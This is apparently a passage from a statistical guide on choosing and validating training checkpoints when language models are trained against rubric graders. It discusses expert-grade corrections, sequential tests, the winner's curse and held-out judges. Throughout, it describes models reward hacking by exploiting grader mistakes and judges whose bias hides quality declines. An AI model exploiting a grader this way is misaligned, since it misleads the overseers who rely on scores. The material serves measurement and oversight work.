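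### Why ten criteria are not ten observations

Grading one answer against ten criteria yields ten verdicts, but they should not add ten independent observations to the sample size, because they all depend on the same piece of writing. For example, a medical answer that leaves out treatment may fail four criteria, on doses, side effects, alternatives and follow-up, largely because of that one omission.

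A common correction divides the number of verdicts by the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\times\text{ICC}$$

Here *m* is the number of criteria per answer, and ICC is the correlation between verdicts on the same answer. With ten criteria and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 3,000 verdicts on 300 answers then carry about as much information as 1,070 independent ones, and ignoring the correlation would make the standard error 40% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a larger underestimate on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

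The simplest solution is to calculate one score per answer and treat each prompt as one observation, as the 436-prompt example does. Prompts can also be related, for instance when several concern the same disease. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, grouping questions by subject raised the number of questions required from 432 to 13,621, because most of the difference between the two models came from a few subjects.

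Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the noise from random sampling but not the variation between prompts. If experts can grade only 400 answers, one answer to each of 400 prompts gives a more precise average than two answers to each of 200. Miller also warns against reducing noise by lowering the model's sampling temperature (the setting that controls how varied its answers are), since this changes the behaviour the team wants to measure.

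### Combining many grader scores with few expert grades

The grader can score many more answers than experts can, but its average is biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert grades to estimate that bias and subtract it. Suppose the grader's average is 72% on 1,000 answers. Experts and the grader both score another 100 answers from the same checkpoint, and the grader's average is 24 points higher than the experts'. The corrected estimate is 72 − 24 = 48%.

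With *N* answers that only the grader scores and a separate random sample of *n* answers that experts score too, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat q=\text{mean grader score}_N-\text{mean gap}_n,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat q)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{gap}}}{n}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for yes-or-no judgments, with human labels as the reference. The estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, but its precision depends on how much the gap between grader and expert varies from answer to answer. A grader that always scores exactly 20 points too high is as useful as a perfect one, because a few expert grades would reveal the 20-point gap.

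The gap between grader and expert scores tends to become more variable as training continues, because only some answers exploit the grader's mistakes. Suppose grader and expert scores each have a standard deviation of 0.25, the grader scores 1,000 answers, and experts score 100. An estimate from the expert scores alone would then have a standard error of 2.5 points.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Grader–expert correlation | Standard error | Expert grades needed for the same precision without the grader |
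|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.3 points | 385 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.2 points | 135 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.6 points | 91 |

Early in a run, 100 expert grades combined with the grader's scores might give as precise an estimate as 385 expert grades alone. Once the correlation has dropped to 0.5, using the grader makes the estimate slightly less precise than the experts' average alone. The method therefore helps least when grader and expert have diverged, which is when the team most needs to know whether to stop. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly concludes that another way of correcting AI judges is more precise than human grading alone only if the judge is accurate enough.

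A refinement called PPI++ lets the team give the grader less weight when it is less informative:

$$\hat q=\text{mean expert score}_n+\lambda\,(\text{mean grader score}_N-\text{mean grader score}_n)$$

At λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the grader, and at λ = 1 it is the same as before. With the best λ, the 100 expert grades in the table would be worth about 434, 173 and 129 grades. The grader still helps a little at a correlation of 0.5, but most of the saving is gone. Inconsistency among the experts also limits the saving, because it adds to the variation in the gap.

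The gap can become more variable as an exploit spreads, then less variable as nearly all answers come to use it. Suppose the grader adds an undeserved 0.5 to every answer with a certain phrase. The bonus gives the gap a standard deviation of 0.15 when 10% of answers have the phrase and 0.25 when half do, but it adds no variation when all of them do, because it is then constant. The correction is therefore least precise while the exploit is spreading, and a team might need extra expert grades only for that period.

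The correction has to come from a random sample of the current checkpoint's answers, because a sample of suspicious-looking answers would exaggerate the gap. Experts should also grade every criterion of the answers they receive. If they grade scattered criteria from many answers, the team won't have complete expert scores to compare with the grader's. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reformulates the method to handle a similar mismatch in search evaluation, where people label single documents but the metric covers a whole query.

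### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only if the team uses the test once. If a team tests ten checkpoints for a decline and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The chance is somewhat lower when all ten comparisons use the same earlier checkpoint, and higher if the team picked that checkpoint for its high score. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the 3-point example, this raises the requirement from 436 prompts to about 740.

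The same problem arises within a single comparison if the team adds prompts in batches and tests after each batch. Testing at the 5% level at five equally spaced points produces a false alarm about 14% of the time. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, credit Armitage and colleagues with calculating the size of this effect in 1969. In Khosravi and Huo's simulation of six equally accurate models, with results checked 200 times, ordinary 5% methods made at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs. People also tend to stop collecting data when a result looks decisive, and the result is often wrong at that point.

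Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial before it ends, and they developed group-sequential tests to solve it. The team plans its checks in advance and sets stricter thresholds, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Pocock's 1977 version uses the same threshold at every check. With five checks, the difference must be at least 2.41 standard errors, compared with the usual 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 version lowers the threshold from 4.56 standard errors at the first check to 2.04 at the fifth, so it stops early only for a very large difference and loses little power at the end. Lan and DeMets later allowed the timing of the checks to vary by spreading the 5% chance of a false alarm over the course of the trial.

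A confidence sequence allows the team to look at any time without a schedule. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the chance that *all* of them contain the true value is at least 95%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on interpreting the inner workings of AI models, gives a simple version for scores between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\theta_n\pm\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

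Here *n* is the number of answers so far, and δ is the total allowed probability of error, such as 0.05. Each sample size gets a share δₙ of it, and the shares add up to δ. This version is easy to compute but far too cautious to detect small declines. After 436 answers, its interval is ±13.7 points, compared with ±2.3 for an ordinary interval when the standard deviation is 0.25.

Better methods account for how much the scores vary. Khosravi and Huo use an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money. To compare two checkpoints, the gambler stakes a fixed fraction of the money on each prompt, betting that the earlier checkpoint will score higher. If that fraction is half, and the earlier checkpoint scores 0.7 and the later one 0.5, the money grows by 10%. If the model has not declined, the bets are fair or unfavourable on average, so the chance of *ever* reaching 20 units is at most 5%.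 The team can check the total after every prompt and declare a decline if it reaches 20. The team has to fix the stakes in advance and present the prompts in random order.

Under the assumptions of the 3-point example, the gambler would typically need about 350 prompts to detect the decline, though an unlucky sequence could take many more. Detecting a 6-point decline would take about 130, so experts could stop grading early when the decline is large.

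Kotawala found that a test which allows unlimited looks needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a test run only once on one large benchmark. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 planned looks and a 2.5% limit on false positives. Methods that didn't correct for repeated looks gave 13% to 15% false positives. A group-sequential test detected a real effect 86.1% of the time and a betting test 72.3%, though the betting test did better under continuous monitoring. A group-sequential test is therefore the better choice for a team that grades in planned batches.

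Sokolova and Sokolov also describe a way to stop for lack of progress, which suits a run that has levelled off. A trial can end when the upper limit of the confidence sequence falls below the smallest benefit that would matter. Similarly, a training team could compare the current checkpoint with an earlier one and stop when the upper limit on the improvement is too small to justify further training. The team could then stop a flat run without waiting for two chance falls.

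Researchers have begun to use these methods during training, but apparently not with expert grades of a language model's checkpoints. *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* (2025) stops an optimiser once a confidence sequence shows that it is close enough to the best solution. Its guarantee covers well-behaved mathematical problems in which the training objective is also the real goal. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) tests a model after every epoch and stops training when the model is accurate enough. Its guarantee for the returned model assumes that performance doesn't decline after reaching the target, but overoptimization can cause such a decline.

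For a rubric run, a team could combine a patience rule with an expert test. A reference judge scores every checkpoint, and the team pauses the run after two consecutive falls in the score. Experts then compare the current checkpoint with an earlier one on about 436 new prompts, because the falls may have been due to chance on the old prompts. If the true curve were flat, the patience rule would still pause most runs, but a single two-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly confirm a decline in only 2.5% of pauses. A slow decline may never produce two consecutive falls, so the team should also schedule a few expert comparisons in advance.

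## How far can the score of the best-looking checkpoint be trusted?

When a run ends, a team may have expert scores for ten checkpoints, each with some measurement error. The checkpoint with the highest score may well be good, but measurement error has probably also raised its score. On average, its score overstates its quality, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Suppose all ten checkpoints are equally good, with a true expert score of 50, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. (If scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 156 prompts give that much error.) The highest of the ten measured scores will then be 53.1 on average. For *K* equally good checkpoints and errors of size σ, the inflation is

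$$\kappa_K\,\sigma$$

where κ is the average of the largest of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten checkpoints it is 1.54, and 1.54 × 2 is about 3.1.

Checkpoints normally answer the same prompts, which reduces the inflation, because an error that all ten scores share can't affect which one wins. If ρ is the correlation between the checkpoints' errors, the part they don't share has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ):

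$$\text{inflation}=\kappa_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Checkpoints | κ | Inflation with independent errors | Inflation with ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

Grading fewer prompts per checkpoint increases the inflation quickly, and a quarter as many prompts would double every figure in the table. Grading more checkpoints increases the inflation only slowly.

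### Inflation and regret

An inflated score can mislead a team about whether a model is ready for release, but it doesn't mean the team chose the wrong checkpoint. The loss from a bad choice is called regret, and it equals the true score of the best available checkpoint minus the true score of the one chosen. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the regret is zero no matter how inflated the chosen checkpoint's score is.

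Regret arises when checkpoints really differ but noise hides the difference. The simplest case has two checkpoints with independent errors of 2 points each.

| True difference | Chance of choosing the worse one | Average regret | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | – | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 point | 36% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 points | 24% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 points | 8% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 8 points | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

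The average regret never exceeds about half a point here, because choosing a worse checkpoint loses little when the true scores are close and is unlikely when they are far apart. The regret is higher with more candidates. If the true scores of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 2 points, the regret averages 0.9 points and the inflation 2.2.

### Choosing the smallest gap

Choosing the checkpoint on which grader and experts differ least tends to favour barely trained checkpoints, even with perfect measurements, because they have had little time to learn the grader's mistakes. In the earlier example with checkpoints A, B and C, A has the smallest gap, but its expert score is 4 points below B's.

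Noise makes the choice worse. If lenient experts happen to grade one checkpoint, its expert score may be 2 points too high, and its gap will then be 2 points too small. The team sees a high expert score and a small gap, which look like two pieces of evidence but come from the same lucky grades. A penalty on the gap amplifies the error, as one can see by rewriting it:

$$\text{grader score}-\lambda\times\text{gap}=(1-\lambda)\times\text{grader score}+\lambda\times\text{expert score}$$

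Any error in the experts' verdicts is multiplied by λ. At λ = 1.5, the 3.1 points of inflation for ten equal checkpoints become 4.6.

A checkpoint can also look better than it is because of chance in which answers were sampled. Suppose that at each of ten checkpoints, 20% of answers contain a phrase that earns an undeserved 0.5 from the grader, so the true gap between grader and expert scores is 10 points. In samples of 100 answers, the share containing the phrase has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the measured gap has a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest of the ten measured gaps will average about 6.9 points, and a team relying on it would underestimate how common the exploit is by about a third.

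### What happened when researchers measured winners again

The studies of real checkpoints so far have used questions with known answers rather than expert grades. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions by searching. Verma first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 got 66.7% right on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, which come from real web searches. On 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

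The winner's curse would predict falls of 11 and 7 points, but ordinary bad luck could also explain them, because the standard error with 36 questions is about 8 points. Measurement conditions may matter as much as sample size. The model averaged 30.8% in its first evaluation and 23.1% in a later one, both with 500 questions per dataset. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Verma lists possible causes, including different question splits and different rules for extracting answers, but had not found the actual one. The training recipe that produced the checkpoint was the best of its family in both evaluations.

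Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated inflation from real improvement more cleanly. They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and saved 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. For 75 runs, they split the test questions in half and chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half. That checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was inflation.

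A larger validation set helped only slightly. Across 60 runs on mathematics, choosing the checkpoint with 305 to 313 validation examples instead of 32 raised accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points. The chosen checkpoint was still only 0.01 points better than the last one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. In twelve new runs on commonsense questions, with a plan fixed in advance, going from 32 to 1,024 validation questions raised accuracy by 0.87 points, but the chosen checkpoint was only 0.09 points better than the last one, again too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

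The models in these runs learned to imitate correct answers and had no grader to exploit, so the results don't show that a rubric-trained model's last checkpoint is good enough. In the science run of Yang and colleagues, the last checkpoint scored about 22 points below the best one according to the reference judge, a difference that even a small sample would reveal. The score inflation that Chang and colleagues found is more likely to carry over to rubric-trained models, because it comes from choosing checkpoints by noisy scores, whatever the training method.

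Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, tried to choose a checkpoint without a validation set. For each checkpoint, their method takes the training log from the preceding 100 steps and ranks the questions by how little probability the model assigned to its own answers. It then averages the training reward on the most uncertain few percent and selects the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that success on the hardest questions distinguishes good checkpoints from worse ones better than success on easy questions does.

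They trained three models of at most 1 billion parameters on each of three sets of mathematics problems and tested the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks. The method was best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 comparisons (6, 9 and 5 of 12 for the three training sets). For one of the training sets, choosing the checkpoint by reward on a validation set was never best.

The evidence is weaker than those counts suggest. Each setup had only three random seeds, and the researchers chose the percentage of questions to keep by accuracy on MATH-500, which was also one of the four test benchmarks. For the weakest model they kept 3%. With 8 questions per step, that leaves about 24 questions per checkpoint, few enough for chance to have a large effect. The method also assumes the training reward is right. In these runs, correct answers earned the reward, but in a rubric run the method could favour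 the checkpoint that exploits the grader best on difficult questions.

### When inflation protects the old model

A team that has chosen a checkpoint may later train it further and ask whether the update is better. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that reusing the old prompts for this comparison makes a false upgrade less likely, because the old model's score on them is inflated. Grading both models on new prompts, the obvious precaution against that inflation, would remove this protection.

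Suppose the old model's true score is 50, but it won the selection with 53. An update that changes nothing of value also has a true score of 50. If it shares none of the old model's luck, it will score about 50 on the same prompts and look 3 points worse. In general,

$$\text{measured gain}=\text{true gain}+\text{update's luck}-\text{old model's luck}$$

The update usually keeps some of the old model's luck on the selection questions, because it starts from that model. In the experiments, which used questions with known answers, the old models scored 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on the selection questions, while their updates scored between 0.1 points too low and 1.5 points too high. The measured gains were therefore 1.1 to 1.75 points too small on average.

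A bias that is in the right direction on average can still allow a high rate of false upgrades, so Chen and Li proved a limit on that rate for one test. The test counts the questions that only the update answers correctly (repairs) and those that only the old model answers correctly (regressions). It accepts the update if repairs outnumber regressions by more than coin flips would plausibly produce. With 20 repairs and 8 regressions, for example, coin flips would do at least that well 1.8% of the time, so the update passes at the 5% level. The chance of accepting an update that isn't better stays at or below 5%, even though the team chose the old model on the same questions.

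The proof needs several assumptions:

- The questions are independent draws from one population, and any new questions come from the same population.
- Every answer is simply right or wrong, and the team applies the same scoring to both models.
- The old model was the top scorer, with ties broken by a fixed rule.
- The team fixed the training recipe for every candidate's update before seeing any results on these questions.

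Rubric training makes most of these assumptions hard to meet. Rubric scores are fractions, so the team would have to mark each answer as a pass or a fail. Experts who grade the update months after the old model may have become stricter, so the two models would not be scored the same way. A team that reads the experts' comments and then trains on the weaknesses they found breaks the last assumption. Chen and Li give an example in which choosing the update this way makes the guarantee fail. The guarantee also covers only a single update, not a long series.

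Reusing old prompts saves expert time because only the update's answers need grading. With 256 new grades, experts can compare the two models on 256 old prompts or 128 new ones. But the old model's inflated score on the reused prompts makes real improvements harder to detect, and in the planned experiments the two effects nearly cancelled. On a task of classifying bank customers' messages, the test with reused prompts accepted 22 of 24 updates from sound training and none of 24 from damaging training. A test with new prompts and the same number of new grades accepted 21 of the updates from sound training and none from damaging training.

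The same bias causes false alarms in stopping rules that compare each checkpoint with the best one so far. If a run has levelled off, a new checkpoint will score about 1.9 points lower on average than the best of the previous ten on the same prompts (with errors of 2 points and ρ = 0.6).

### Grading the finalist again

The most reliable way to correct the winning checkpoint's score is to have experts grade its answers to prompts that weren't used to choose it. The new score is right on average, but it can still be imprecise. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this with models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions with known answers. When the set had 16 questions, the reported gains had a typical error of 15.5 points. Scoring the first and the current instructions on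 64 new questions removed the bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. They estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

If the winning checkpoint scored 53 at first but scores 50 on the new prompts, it would be wrong to switch to a runner-up that scored 52 at first, because that 52 is inflated too. It is better to have experts grade both checkpoints on the new prompts from the start. Picking the one with the higher new score brings back a little inflation, at most 0.56 standard errors on average.

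Using half of an existing set to choose and the other half to confirm avoids the need for a new set, but it makes the choice less accurate. Hu and Tang tried this with 16 questions, accepting a rewrite only if it won on both halves. Over whole runs, their models ended 1.6 points lower than with the simple rule, though the standard error was 1.2 points.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use the data more fully. Their method, SIREN, starts with a fixed shortlist and a pool of new prompts. It splits the pool many times, each time weighting the candidates by their scores on one part and measuring them on the other, and then averages the results. This average estimates how well the whole selection procedure works rather than how good one checkpoint is. In the main experiments, the weights depended only weakly on the scores. Two candidates with scores of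 0.60 and 0.50 would get about 52% and 48%, so the result is close to the shortlist's average. A team that always ships the top scorer would need weights that favor high scores much more strongly, and the theory doesn't directly cover always choosing the highest scorer.

### Correcting the score without new grades

If experts have no more time, a team can estimate the inflation from the grades it already has. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) does this for public leaderboards by resampling. With 300 prompts, the paper's default would be to draw 169 at random, with repeats allowed, find the top checkpoint on that draw, and subtract its score on all 300 from its score on the draw. The average difference over thousands of draws, multiplied by √(169/300), estimates the inflation.

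When models were ranked on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored again on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73 across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems scored by automatic tests, it lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The correction accounts for correlations between models but assumes that the tasks are independent. It changes the reported score but not the choice of winner.

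Shrinkage can change the choice as well. It moves each measured score towards the average of all the checkpoints, and moves noisy scores further:

$$\text{shrunken score}=\text{average}+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{measured score}-\text{average})$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true scores and *e* is the part of the standard error that the checkpoints don't share. Suppose the average score is 48 and *s* is 2 points. A checkpoint with a score of 54 and an error of 4 points shrinks to 49.2, while one with a score of 52 and an error of 1 point shrinks to 51.2 and becomes the better choice. If every checkpoint has the same error, shrinking the scores doesn't change their order.

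When Hu and Tang selected rewrites on 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage was 5.0 points too large on average. Shrinkage reduced this overestimate to 0.6 points. But estimates of the shrinkage factor from single runs were imprecise, and a team with only ten checkpoints will have the same difficulty estimating *s*. Shrinking towards a plain average also ignores the shape of the training curve. Early checkpoints can be expected to score below average, so it makes more sense to shrink towards a smooth curve through the scores.

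A simple way to smooth the scores is to average each checkpoint's score with those of its two neighbours. If the errors are independent, this cuts the typical error from 2 points to about 1.2, and the inflation of the best score among ten equally good checkpoints from 3.1 points to less than 1.7. In practice the benefit is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints write similar answers and so tend to have similar errors. Smoothing also flattens a real peak. If three successive checkpoints have true scores of 49, 50 and 45, the middle one gets a smoothed score of 48. Smoothing can also hide a bad checkpoint between two good ones, so the team should check the chosen checkpoint's own score before shipping it.

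### The earliest checkpoint within one standard error

Statisticians often choose the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best, a rule that Breiman and colleagues proposed in 1984. The natural equivalent for a training run is to choose the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best. This suits the overoptimization curve, on which stopping at half the peak distance loses less score than continuing to twice the peak distance.

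Suppose steps 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 have expert scores of 44, 48, 50.5, 51.3, 52 and 51.5, each with a standard error of 2 points. The rule accepts any score above 50, which is one standard error below the best, and picks step 150 because it is the earliest to qualify. But when all the checkpoints answered the same prompts, the team should instead use the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints' scores, which is 2√(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. If ρ is 0.9, this standard error is 0.9 points, the cutoff rises to 51.1, and the rule picks step 200.

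Work in other fields shows that the correction matters. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) found that the original rule chose much too simple models in a nuclear physics problem, because it ignored the correlation between candidates fitted to the same data. A version that accounted for the correlation did well with a suitably chosen threshold. *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (2026) applied the rule to simulated medical data, using the standard error of paired differences, and picked the true model in 184 of 200 datasets.

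When scores are noisy, the rule can choose a checkpoint that has learned very little. A similar problem occurred in the statistical study *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026), which used the rule to decide which variables a model should include. In three difficult settings, the rule chose a model with no variables in 46% to 98% of trials.

For a training run, the danger depends on how large the noise is relative to the total gain. In the science run of Mahmoud and colleagues with the weak grader, the panel's score rose by 5.5 points. With 50 shared prompts and the assumptions used earlier for detecting a 3-point fall, the standard error of a difference is 3.2 points, so the rule could accept a checkpoint with less than half of the gain. With 436 prompts, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the rule gives up much less. The rule is a sensible way to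 choose among nearly equal checkpoints when the scores are precise, but it doesn't make up for having too few grades.

### Reusing one set of prompts for many runs

A team that has paid experts to write 300 prompts with rubrics will want to reuse them. Suppose it trains 20 models with different settings, grades ten checkpoints from each on the same prompts, and keeps the best of the 200. If all the checkpoints were equally good and their scores had errors of 2 points, the winner's score would be inflated by about 5.5 points, or 3.5 with ρ = 0.6.

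Reuse makes scores even less reliable when each result influences the next run. The team keeps the settings that did well on these 300 prompts, so later models inherit choices that suit this set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that the usual error formulas assume the model and the test set are independent, so they no longer apply directly once the results guide development, even if the prompts stay secret and no model trains on them. The paper also notes that reuse is a bigger problem for a benchmark with several criteria, because many more models can be the best on some weighting of them. This applies to a team that tracks expert score, agreement and safety separately.

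Reusing a small set of questions inflates scores much more than reusing a large one. When Hu and Tang's models reused 16 questions for up to 20 rounds, their final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 questions, they were 1 to 5 points too high.

Reusing public benchmarks has often caused less overfitting than theory would suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a survey of machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that models keep roughly the same ranking on a new version of a benchmark. Expert-graded sets are usually much smaller than these benchmarks, though, so their scores probably become unreliable after fewer uses.

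Stricter rules for accepting changes can keep an evaluation set usable for longer. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) controls the chance of error across a series of decisions on one benchmark. In its experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements. Its method accepted no false improvements, and its final models scored within 0.04 points of the best.

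A team that relies on experts also has less to gain from keeping old prompts than a team with an answer key. An answer key can be reused for every future model, but experts have to grade each new checkpoint's answers even if the prompts are old. Changing prompts between runs therefore adds no grading, though the team has to write new prompts and rubrics. Comparisons with earlier runs also become less precise unless experts grade the older model on the new prompts too. Experts should grade the finalist on reserved prompts that the team hasn't used to make any earlier choice.

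## Can cheaper signals stand in for expert grades?

Comparing two checkpoints precisely enough to detect a 3-point fall can take experts about 73 hours, so a team would prefer a score that a computer can produce overnight. Such a score can replace the experts only if it stops rising near the point where the expert score peaks. A high correlation with the expert score doesn't guarantee this, because almost all scores rise together for much of a run.

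Mahmoud and colleagues give the panel's score at ten evenly spaced checkpoints of their medical run with the weak grader. The number of training steps has a correlation of 0.77 with that score, but it only rises, so it can't show when to stop. Regret is a better test of a signal than correlation. It measures how much expert score a team would lose by choosing the checkpoint where the signal peaks instead of the one the experts scored highest.

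### Held-out graders

One substitute is a second grader that plays no part in training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons of answers in half and used each half to train a preference model, which predicts the answer people will prefer. They then used one model to reward a language model during training and the other only to check its progress. The two models' scores rose together at first, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first.

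This test finds only the errors that the two preference models don't share. Both learned from the same pool of people judging the same kinds of answers, so both might, for example, overrate long answers. If a language model gains 10 undeserved points from the first and 8 from the second, these errors add only 2 points to the gap between their scores.

Today's reference panels reduce the problem by combining judges from different developers. Measured against the grades of medical and science experts, the individual judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored 79.4 to 81.3 macro-F1. Counting a criterion as failed only when all three judges rejected it did no better, scoring 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. A panel may therefore agree with experts no more than a good grader does, but it has the advantage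 that training has not optimised the answers against it.

Three judges also give fewer than three independent opinions. On the untrained model's answers, each panel member matched the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. If each were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, any two would agree on only 68%. So when the judges disagree with the experts, they probably do so together in most cases. This could be due to shared mistakes or to noise in the experts' verdicts, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

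### Whether calibration lasts through training

Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel on answers from GPT-4 models, and no one appears to have compared a reference panel with experts on answers from late checkpoints. Similarly, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists earlier studies that use a judge's probabilities as rewards and notes that none measured calibration on the model's own answers during training.

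The closest check is a small one in CHERRL, the test environment with planted biases. Wang and colleagues compared their own scores with the clean judge's but did not report results for early and late steps separately.

A judge calibrated on a small sample can be unreliable on a larger one, even when no model is being trained against it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge until it exactly matched human labels in 80% of cases on a small subset of software projects, but it matched them in 51.9% of cases on the full set of 54 projects. Training against a judge can make it even less reliable. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems with known answers, using a judge to supply the reward. The judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. A judge not used for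 the reward would probably stay reliable for longer.

A reference judge whose bias changes during training can hide a decline in answer quality. Suppose the judge overrates answers by 4 points early in the run and by 9 points late. A true fall of 3 points would then look like a gain of 2.

To detect such a change, experts need to grade answers from different stages of training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which is about correcting the training judge, explains why one stage isn't enough. A sample from the untrained model will miss the error if the judge overrates a kind of answer that model rarely writes, and a sample from the trained model will miss it if the judge underrates ordinary answers, because training steers the model away from them. The paper therefore draws samples that cover both kinds of answer. For a reference judge, a team could take half the calibration answers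 from the starting model and half from a late checkpoint of an earlier run, then compare the judge's average error on the two halves.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge. The self-internalization gap measures how differently a model writes with and without the rubric in front of it. At each checkpoint, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put the question's rubric in the model's instructions and sample ten answers.
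2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to each answer with the rubric present.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same quantity for the same answers.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average the differences over all answers to 300 questions.

In symbols, with ℓ for the average log-probability per token,

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

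Suppose an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it. The gap is −0.30, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. If the average without the rubric later rises to −0.65, the gap shrinks to −0.15. The average gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it.

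This could work because a model following the rubric moves towards answers that meet the criteria, while a model exploiting the grader moves towards answers that only seem to meet them. If so, the gap should stop closing once the model mainly exploits the grader.

In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the peaks for three model sizes, all trained on medical questions with the weak grader.

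| Model size (parameters) | Panel score peaks | Self-internalization gap peaks | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Step 250 | Step 250 | Step 475 |
| 14 billion | Step 200 | Step 200 | Step 450 |
| 32 billion | Step 400 | Step 325 | Step 400 |

Choosing the checkpoint by this gap lost at most 0.13 points of panel score, while choosing by the grader's score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

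These results are promising, but the runs were an easy test because even choosing by the grader's score gave a fairly good checkpoint. In the 7-billion-parameter medical run, the panel's score was 37.9% at both step 250 and step 350, so the exact position of the peak hardly mattered. In the science run with the weak grader, the panel's score fell by only about half a point between its peak and step 450. With the strong grader, every measure peaked near the end, so training to the end would have worked just as well. None of the runs had a collapse like the 22-point fall in Yang and colleagues' science run.

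Each configuration also had only one training seed, so the confidence intervals cover the choice of prompts but not the variation between runs. The target was the AI panel's score, and nobody has compared the gap with experts' scores. Mahmoud and colleagues located the peaks after training had finished, which is easier than recognising a peak at step 250 with no later data.

The same model writes the answers with and without the rubric, so if it learned to use an exploit in both cases, the gap could close while all the answers got worse. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade answers written with the rubric at ten checkpoints of each weak-grader run. Those answers scored between 75% and 83% in medicine and between 65% and 69% in science, with little or no decline. Answers written without the rubric never scored above 38% in medicine or 36% in science. This is reassuring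 for those two runs, but the check requires the expensive panel that the gap is supposed to replace.

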